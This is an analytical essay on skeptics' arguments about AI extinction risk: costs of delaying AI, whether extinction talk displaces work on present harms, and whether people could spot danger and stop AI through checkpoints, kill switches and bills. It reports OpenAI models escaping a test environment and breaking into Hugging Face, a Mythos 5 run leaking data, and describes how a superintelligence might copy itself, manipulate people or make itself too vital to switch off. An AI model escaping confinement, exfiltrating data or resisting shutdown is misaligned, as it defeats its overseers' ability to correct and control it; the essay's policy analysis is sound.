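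Alexander, who wrote some of the text, uses such forecasts to answer people who want faster progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he says that if Andreessen wants a cure for cancer by 2050, the plan will deliver one by 2035. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

Those benefits exist only in a scenario written by people who want the plan adopted. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then worldwide distribution. Trials would probably delay a superintelligence's treatments too, at least at first. He also accepts that earlier medical progress would make waiting much less harmful. If people could expect a 90 per cent fall in age-related decline within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would add no more to their risk of death than waiting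 less than ten years does now.

Suppose, though, that the plan brought no medical progress at all. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under present conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if the world follows the plan. Take the risk of killing everyone as 50 per cent for a launch in 2030 and 15 per cent for one in 2040. At today's death rate, about 7.6 per cent of people now alive would die of other causes during the delay. The share who lived to see a successful launch would be:

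- Launch in 2030: 50%
- Launch in 2040: 92.4% × 85% ≈ 79%

On those figures, the delay is clearly better, even if only existing people count. But if the risk in 2030 were 1 per cent, launching then would leave 99 per cent of them alive, while waiting until 2040 would leave at most 92.4 per cent. So the skeptic's first premise matters a great deal to the choice between launching now and launching later, though Bostrom doesn't need it to choose between now and never. The choice between now and later also depends on how much safer the delay would make AI, and researchers have little evidence about that.

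The gains and losses from shorter pauses may both be small. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends Jones's work to a six-month pause that reduces AI's yearly risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. In most cases the pause did slightly more harm than good because it postponed growth, with losses of around 0.4 per cent of the value of the future. In the best case it gained 3.27 per cent.

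### Which benefits a delay would postpone

AI has had successes in mathematics and software, but most of its largest promised benefits have not arrived, and Todd found little effect so far on GDP or employment. A delay would therefore mainly postpone expected gains, and economists disagree widely about their size.

Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute, which is part of an AI company, set out three scenarios for the American economy. In the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth by 2030, and postponing that boost by a year would cost the United States at most about $155 billion. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 per cent a year. A year's delay would cost around $4 trillion relative to ordinary growth of 2 per cent. But AI that capable would also give people more reason to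 worry about losing control of it. A skeptic who expects only modest progress can't use the $4 trillion as an argument against delay.

People would also keep the AI they already have unless a government banned its use. Kokotajlo expects that even if AI never improved again, the spread of existing systems would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. A halt to new models would still postpone any cure that only a better model could find, so the loss depends on how much of the medical benefit existing systems can deliver.

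Some measures protect present benefits at the expense of future ones. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and development. Customers would get more from today's models, but better models would arrive later. Gan's proposal to move computing power from customers to safety research would instead sacrifice present benefits for future ones.

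Restrictions can also apply only where AI could do the most harm. Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting low-risk industries adopt AI freely while keeping it out of high-risk ones until people know more about the danger. Under this rule, hospitals could use AI to read scans, but governments could not use it in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The approach works less well against a misaligned superintelligence, which might do harm from inside a low-risk industry or before anyone put it to use.

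Other measures would cause almost no delay. Protecting whistleblowers does not slow research, and neither does publishing how companies train their models, although rivals might then catch up faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that hardware for checking what data centres are doing would cost less than $10 billion at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The hardware is mainly meant to make a later slowdown possible, but installing it would not commit anyone to slowing down. Andreessen's objection that delay leads to deaths has little force against a measure that adds so little to the cost of a data centre.

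## Whether worry about extinction displaces work on present harms

Skeptics who put AI's present harms first are less troubled by delayed cures, which are Andreessen's complaint, than by biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs. They think these harms get too little attention because so many people are talking about extinction. Worry about extinction displaces work on present harms if those harms receive less public concern, money, research or legislation than they would have without it.

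Displacement is hard to observe because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Even if funding for work on biased algorithms doubled while extinction was in the news, it might have tripled without that news. A harm can also be badly neglected for reasons unrelated to worry about extinction.

The complaint became common in mid-2023. Swoboda and colleagues report that Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, saw talk of an existential threat as a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply, quotes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". In a 2024 blog post, Thorstad added that companies use the subject to look responsible while escaping pressure over the harm they already do.

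El Louadi goes further, arguing that the public may come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, makes a milder criticism in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to superintelligence getting "outsized attention" when existing models already need governing.

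### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues turn these complaints into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
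4. It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on AI that may exist in the future.

The second premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than worry about extinction, and could have caused that worry too. Executives were influential long before anyone discussed AI and extinction, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down dangers. AI companies also react to present harms when their reputations are at stake. Google, for example, took an image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024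 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller ones.

One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the paper's reasoning about investment seems sound regardless. Its reply about executives is less complete. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from present harms, and deny only that talk of extinction gave them their influence. Lazar and colleagues worried instead that the rules these executives proposed against future rogue AI would strengthen their hold on the industry, which could happen even if the executives were already influential.

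The formal argument also leaves out a simpler way displacement could happen. Richards and colleagues point out that people have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. If a researcher moves from studying bias to studying misalignment, one fewer person is studying bias, whatever executives or politicians intended. Someone can therefore reject all four effects and still think that displacement occurs.

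Richards and colleagues claim that prioritizing existential risk may impair work on known harms, but not vice versa. Limited attention doesn't explain this asymmetry, since a legislator who spends the year on deepfakes also has less time for extinction risk. The claim makes sense only if work on known harms also lowers the risk of extinction, as they believe it does.

Even if total attention is finite, the share that goes to AI can grow. A parliament might set up an AI committee because its members fear extinction, and the committee might then spend most of its time on deepfakes. Attention would shift from some subject unrelated to AI to present harms. Richards and colleagues worry that climate change, pandemics and nuclear war could lose attention in this way, but nearly all the available evidence is about AI's other harms.

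### What the public worries about

The best experimental evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants and hypotheses registered in advance. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

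Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings as follows:

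| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The more hypotheses researchers test, the more likely they are to find an effect by chance. After a correction for this, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second are statistically significant. So the headlines made people more worried about existential risk and, if anything, slightly more worried about the harm AI could do now.

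The only sign of displacement is the drop of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about existential risk thought that present harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The June figures are precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. In every group that month, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, and more capable of doing so.

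But reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for three years. A participant can also rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that worry about extinction simply distracts individuals, but leave open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes makes a similarly limited claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

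*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a later study, did make people choose between messages. In October 2025, it tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

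Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, and ranked only fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The study tested only three messages about extinction, and people who call a message compelling may not act on it. But Trippenbach and colleagues had no obvious reason to want this result, since they consider extinction a real danger and want the public to press for measures against it. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, and hope that the resulting demand for regulation will reduce the larger risks too.

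Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 statement on extinction, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting suicides linked to chatbots. A subject that interests the public so little is unlikely to be distracting people from worries about jobs. But they cite research that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions largely determine policy. If displacement occurs, it is more likely to affect legislators, donors and researchers than voters.

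### Laws, money and research

In December 2023 the AI governance researcher Erich Grunewald looked for evidence of displacement in policy and funding. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his findings that searches for AI ethics had risen or held steady, and that organisations working on it had kept their funding. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Britain's AI Safety Summit the same month concentrated on existential risk, though governments have some reason to use an international meeting to discuss a danger that would affect them all. Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak by itself. He was also writing only months after extinction became a prominent subject, when many grants and bills would already have been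 under way.

There is now a longer record for American states. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from a firm that tracks state lawmaking, legislators introduced 635 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 99 of them. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 and enacted 145. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorts the 2025 bills that it tracked by subject:

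| Subject | Share of bills |
|---|---|
| Government use of AI | 14.6% |
| Automated or high-risk decisions | 11.7% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| Health | 8.8% |
| AI safety | 5.4% |
| Frontier or foundation models | 2.9% |

Even if all the bills in the last two rows had been about extinction, they would make up only about a twelfth of the total. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) reports that 65 of the bills enacted in 2025, or 48 per cent, concerned deepfakes.

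In 2026 state legislators turned to companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) counts more than 100 bills on these chatbots and 14 states that enacted such laws or similar ones, up from two the year before. Connecticut addressed both kinds of danger in one law. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that the law sets rules for developers of the most advanced models, for chatbots and for young people's safety. Connecticut had given up on a broader bill covering developers and users of AI, which a critic could cite as evidence of displacement, but that bill had already failed twice, and New York's Senate passed a broad bill against algorithmic discrimination this year.

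These figures make it hard to argue that fear of extinction has left state legislators no time for present harms. But they don't measure how much work went into each bill, and a short ban on sexual deepfakes probably takes less work than a system for supervising AI companies.

Worry about extinction may displace work on present harms more at specialist regulators than in legislatures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that bodies such as the European Commission's AI Office must divide limited resources among many risks. If they overestimate the risk of losing control of AI, they may neglect harms that are more immediate and easier to measure. The paper offers this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how often it happens. It also argues that safeguards are unlikely to keep up with AI's abilities without deliberate intervention,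 so underestimating the risk could do harm too.

The amounts of money look more worrying, though they don't by themselves show displacement. Thorstad mentions more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute alone, and philanthropists now give AI safety perhaps $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year. The $200 million that the ten foundations promised is small by comparison. But safety donations displace work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have paid for work on problems like bias or deepfakes. For the largest of them, the more likely alternative is global health, so critics who want more spent on AI's present harms have little reason to object.

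Some present harms do get too little research. *Brainrot* (2026) argues this about addiction to AI and about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using. It lists likely causes, including that companies concentrate on harms the law already covers, that profit guides much of their work, and that effects on the mind are hard to identify. The paper leaves testing these causes to later research, but none of the three depends on worry about extinction. If they are the main causes, persuading people to stop discussing extinction would do little to increase research on addiction.

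At least one prominent critic has changed his mind. Narayanan wrote with Lazar in 2023 that other AI risks were more urgent, but said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks people working on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though the two groups are generally unwilling to work together.

### Whether correcting human failings is enough

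Even if nothing has been displaced so far, separate work on extinction might still be unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary human limits such as ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and malice, including those of companies and governments. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
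2. People can therefore reduce the risk by correcting the relevant failings.
3. They have good reasons to correct those failings anyway.
4. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

This idea has some appeal. An engineer who trains a model on bad data, a manager who trusts it too much and a politician who protects a local company are all dangerous well before anyone builds a superintelligence. If better training, management and regulation would deal with these problems, a skeptic could get protection from extinction through sensible policy, without separate work on it.

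The last step of the argument is the weakest. A reason to correct human failings doesn't remove the reasons to do other things too, and people may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. An error in AISI's instructions, plainly a human failing, misled Mythos 5 in some runs. But it took further experiments on the model's behaviour to show that correcting the error would not have been enough.

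The first step is also doubtful. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work independently and behave responsibly, but whose discoveries are dangerous in combination. A defender could answer that failing to foresee the combination is a kind of human frailty. On that definition, any harm from any technology comes from human frailty, so the first step is true but trivial, and the advice to correct human failings is too general to act on. Most road accidents involve human error, for example, but engineers still have to choose between crash barriers and lower speed limits. A defender could make the advice more specific by saying, for instance, that companies should not let AI agents do research unsupervised. But that requires knowing what unsupervised agents might do, and finding that out is part of the work that is unnecessary according to the argument.

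People may also be unable to correct their failings well enough. If ninety-nine companies out of a hundred became careful, the hundredth could still build something that escaped its control. Experts also make mistakes. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. People can learn from mistakes with most technologies, but they might get only one attempt with a superintelligence.

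### Measures that serve both aims

A useful point in the argument from frailty is that many measures against ordinary failings also reduce existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present harms can make other existential risks worse. For instance, false stories spread by AI could make it harder for governments to trust each other during a nuclear crisis. Work against disinformation would then help with both the present harm and the nuclear risk, although the paper describes possible mechanisms and does not estimate the size of the effect.

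Independent audits are a more direct example. The AI researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in TIME in 2023 that audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and could in future catch AI systems that subvert human control. The tests would differ, and someone who knows how to measure racial bias may not know how to detect sabotage. But both kinds of auditor need a legal right to examine the model, and one law can give it to them. Brauner and Chan also wanted human oversight of critical decisions. Richards and colleagues agree in the case of nuclear weapons. They also favour teaching people to recognise manipulation by AI, which would help against both today's fraudsters and more capable AI.

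Other measures against extinction risk do conflict with work on present harms. Some companies publish their models so that anyone can download, study and modify them. Richards and colleagues accept that limiting this would make sense if the aim were to prevent an autonomous AI from spreading beyond human control. But the same limits could make AI systems less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly. Whatever a government decides will set back one of these aims. However, the limits could also reduce some present harms, because openly released image generators make it easier to produce sexual deepfakes.

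Smaller conflicts arise in research. Richards and colleagues worry that scientists who have to fill in questionnaires about existential risk will spend less time checking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing biased and abusive material from training data, which may reduce present harms but, on some views of existential risk, would do nothing about a misaligned superintelligence.

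In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want more effort put into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning those models or keeping them away from dangerous people is enough. They favour a range of defences that includes alignment, but they call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central.

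A skeptic can support much of this without deciding how likely extinction is. Hospitals with good protective equipment would be better prepared for both a natural epidemic and a pathogen designed with AI. Software companies that repair flaws quickly protect their customers from criminals and would also make it harder for a rogue AI to break into other systems.

Resilience offers less protection against the worst outcomes, because nobody recovers from extinction. Protective equipment could save enough people in a plague to prevent extinction, but it would not help people regain control from an AI that already ran their hospitals and governments. Kapoor and colleagues expect human institutions to change more slowly than AI's abilities, which they think will hold back AI's effects on society. The same slowness would delay the reforms they recommend. If AI became dangerous within a few years,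 a government that relied mainly on those reforms might not complete them in time.

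## Whether people would notice the danger and stop in time

Slow reforms matter less if people can see an AI catastrophe coming and stop it in time, as many skeptics think they could. In a passage from *Enlightenment Now* that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Pinker says a straightforward way to deal with a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof is "don't build one".

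In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, was asked about computers that might want to destroy humanity. He replied, "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" According to Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears*, he went on to describe a race in which people turn off one computer after another while the AI moves to the next, and dismissed it as a movie plot that "the state of the earth" did not currently support.

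In 2016 Schmidt took it for granted that people would switch off a dangerous AI, but he later changed his view, at least in part. In May 2023 he called AI an "existential risk" that could mean "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses ‘existential risk’ and could kill many people*. His main worry was misuse, which is compatible with his earlier remarks about rogue machines. But by 2024 he was urging people to prepare to switch AI off. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, quotes him as saying that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it", and that people must make sure the AI cannot stop them.

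Richards and colleagues give a longer version of the argument that doesn't depend on a single decision. People would have a chance to reconsider at each major step towards an economy that could run without them. Governments would have to build the weapons an AI might use, and "data centers do not build themselves". Richards and colleagues therefore expect that "we will know in advance" when the danger is becoming more credible.

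Swoboda and colleagues extract five checkpoints from these arguments:

1. People decide whether to build a superintelligent AI.
2. They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
3. They decide whether to automate the whole economy.
4. They decide whether to give the AI access to weapons of mass destruction or the means of biological warfare.
5. If the AI begins to threaten them, they decide whether to shut it down.

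The formal argument concludes that people can prevent a catastrophe. To call extinction unlikely, a skeptic also needs to claim that people will prevent it. Similarly, a bank can't predict how many of its customers will be in debt next year from the fact that anyone can avoid debt by not borrowing.

People who think the danger is severe often give the same advice as Pinker, which is not to build a doomsday computer. Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that humanity can decide not to build superintelligence, though his plan would take a good deal of work. He wants governments to measure and cap the computing power that goes into AI, and to make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

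### What has to go right at a checkpoint

A checkpoint is useful only if people recognise they have reached it, agree to stop, and still have the power to stop. Suppose they have a 70 per cent chance of recognising it, a 50 per cent chance of agreeing if they do, and a 90 per cent chance of being able to act on the agreement. The checkpoint then has about a 32 per cent chance of working. With five such independent checkpoints, the chance that all fail is only about 15 per cent.

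But the checkpoints probably aren't independent, since an AI that was good at hiding its aims might get past all five. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that people recognise none of the checkpoints and a 70 per cent chance that they recognise all of them. The chance that every checkpoint fails then rises to about 34 per cent, even though each one alone is as likely to work as before. A long list of checkpoints is therefore less reassuring if the same mistake could defeat them all.

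### Before anyone builds a superintelligence

Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence. People clearly can act at this stage. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls stopped access to two models on 12 June and that access returned on 1 July. The company complied, and the models did nothing to prevent the suspension.

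It is harder to know when to use that power. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new models have gained abilities nobody predicted, that developers understand little of how their systems work, and that a breakthrough can bring sudden progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of how a sensible warning sign can fail. A regulator who tracked only pretraining loss, a measure of progress based on how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, would have missed the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3. The two models had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

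A legal definition of superintelligence can have a similar problem. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September that they would propose a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their definition includes any system that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the American government. Nobody could safely test a finished system for that ability, so a regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

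Even when people recognise a danger, they may not agree to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. No leading lab joined, and companies went on to build more powerful models. Swoboda and colleagues infer that if companies would not pause while AI's economic benefits were still limited, we have little reason to expect them to act responsibly when the stakes are highest.

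But the companies may have judged, correctly, that the models of 2023 were not very dangerous. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought slowing down made little sense at the time. In his view, models could not yet work coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. If he was right, the failed pause is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a better-founded warning.

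That warning may have come in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a confined test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) complained that people were largely treating the incident as a "giant oopsie" that required no new laws. But on 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed within hours. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a petition asking the government to help set a slower pace, as NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports.

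So Richards and colleagues were partly right that people would notice the danger, but agreement has been harder to reach. Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China has called the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

The companies have not clearly slowed down either. In November, METR found that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. This does not show that the company ignored its own advice, because Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was still doing its assessment, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes. But METR also thinks development could accelerate further by default. Earlier in the year, according to Terms.Law's *Trump AI Policy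 Analysis 2026* (2026), Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training whenever it could not prove that its safety measures were good enough. It would now pause only if it was leading the AI race and there was also a material risk of catastrophe.

A country might not need its rivals' agreement to slow down for a while. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the United States could probably restrict its own companies without losing its lead. This makes a pause of several months more realistic, but it helps much less if making AI safe takes ten years, because Chinese companies would still make some progress and could eventually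 build a dangerous system themselves.

### Once a superintelligence exists

Swoboda and colleagues place the other four checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence and think they offer little protection. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets and win people over with persuasive messages or by impersonating someone they trust. It could break into military networks even if no one gave it access to weapons. It would also expect people to try to shut it down, so it could copy itself to many places beforehand or make itself so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage.

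This reply assumes much of what some skeptics doubt. A superintelligence by definition outdoes people at nearly everything, so it would outwit them in finance, persuasion and hacking. Pinker doubts that any system could be so versatile, so he has no reason to accept that one is coming. Someone with his view could expect the off switch to work on every AI that people actually build.

Richards and colleagues can't make the same complaint so easily, because they grant for the sake of argument that AI becomes better than people at almost any cognitive task. They consider whether it could manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They propose teaching people to recognise manipulation, but that seems optimistic when the AI is, by assumption, better at persuasion than any person.

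An AI that thinks better than people would not necessarily beat them. A chess grandmaster who gives up enough pieces can lose to an amateur. If a superintelligence needed thousands of specialised chips to run, it could not hide on a few stolen laptops, and people could look for large data centres whose electricity use was unexplained. So its ability to escape would depend partly on how much hardware it needed, which its intelligence alone does not determine.

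AI may also become hard to switch off well before it is superintelligent. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, though surviving a worldwide effort to shut them down would be much harder. If hospitals came to depend on an AI system that was no cleverer than their staff, turning it off could still kill patients. People would need to keep other ways of doing the work, or they might not dare to turn it off.

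A bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would turn Schmidt's prediction into a legal duty by requiring companies developing advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems. A kill switch would help most against systems that are dangerous but cannot yet interfere with it, so companies would need to install and test it early.

The order of the checkpoints could also vary. Companies could automate much of the economy, or governments could put AI in charge of weapons, before anyone built a superintelligence. People would make those decisions while they still had the power to refuse, although pressure from rivals might make it hard to refuse. But if they gave up control of the economy and the weapons, fewer checkpoints would remain when a superintelligence arrived.

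### How long the warning has to last

The checkpoints argument also bears on opportunity cost. If people will get a clear warning, they can spend their money on other things until it comes. Whether this is wise depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose a dangerous AI would arrive in year 10, and that doing the research, passing the laws and training the inspectors would take four years:

| Clear warning comes in | Preparation ends in | Result |
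|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | Year 9 | One year to spare |
| Year 6 | Year 10 | Just in time |
| Year 8 | Year 12 | Two years too late |

Suppose also that preparation costs $10 billion a year and there is only a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real. Preparing whether or not it is real would cost $40 billion. If a reliable warning would come by year 6, people could wait and spend the $40 billion only if it came, at an average cost of $2 billion. A skeptic could then reasonably object to spending anything now without claiming the danger is imaginary.

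If the warning came only in year 8, people would have to start preparing in year 6 to be ready in time. They would spend $20 billion before finding out whether the danger was real, and the average cost would rise to $21 billion. That might still be worth paying, but the skeptic could no longer say that waiting is almost free. Anyone who refused to spend the money early would accept a 5 per cent chance of being caught unprepared.

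The example assumes that people know when the AI would arrive, which favors waiting. Outside the example, Amodei worries that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He also thinks that an additional year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. If critical levels are about a year away, then by his estimate people are already a year or two short of the time they need. These are one executive's guesses, and losing the internet would not mean extinction. But they describe a situation in which the warning has already come and waiting longer would be risky.

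But people don't have to do all the preparation early. Governments could now take the steps that are slow but cost little, such as passing a law that lets officials act once inspectors find a particular danger, and leave the expensive ones until there is more evidence. Even a skeptic who trusts future warnings has a reason to support this, since a warning is more useful to people who can respond quickly.

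### Laws that could act as checkpoints

Governments have been slow to prepare. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, two years and nine months after the pause letter. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

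These laws mainly help people to recognise danger. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, written when SB 53 was still a bill, lists the bill's main requirements, including publishing safety policies, protecting whistleblowers and reporting safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law requires the most serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls Illinois's law the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies four measures that recur in state and international rules, none of which is a power to halt a model: a safety plan, public disclosure of the plan, assessment of dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risk.

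A report that arrives after 15 days can still help officials and other companies prevent the next incident. But AISI shut down its Mythos 5 runs about an hour after noticing that data was leaving, and waiting 15 days might have been too long. An annual audit could miss a model that a company trained and used between two inspections. Companies also monitor their own systems, though imperfectly, and in a fast-moving emergency they would probably be the first to know.

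Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico revealed in October, does include a power to stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out the conditions:

- The model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.
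- The Commerce Department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and the judge agrees. No other government department, agency or officer may suspend it.

Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

Critics objected that the test sets the bar too high. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government could not act if a model seemed likely to kill only a few people. That is a fair complaint about smaller disasters, but it matters little for extinction, which would far exceed the threshold of 50 people. The requirement that the danger be "imminent" is a bigger obstacle to preventing extinction, because a court that has to wait until then may act too late if people need years to prepare.

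A rival bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, also lets the government suspend AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants its sponsors to add ways to make companies fix gaps in their safety measures earlier. Anthropic may be open to a broader test. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the company aimed to let a court block a model that has dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A judge could apply that standard before anyone could show that a disaster was about to happen.

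There is also a case for making models hard to ban. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Bullock considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but says that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency shutdown powers, in case a president used them against a company he disliked. The government had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend models in June, so the company has a reason to want a judge involved. But each extra safeguard against abuse reduces the time available to act on a warning.

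Congress may not pass either bill soon. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

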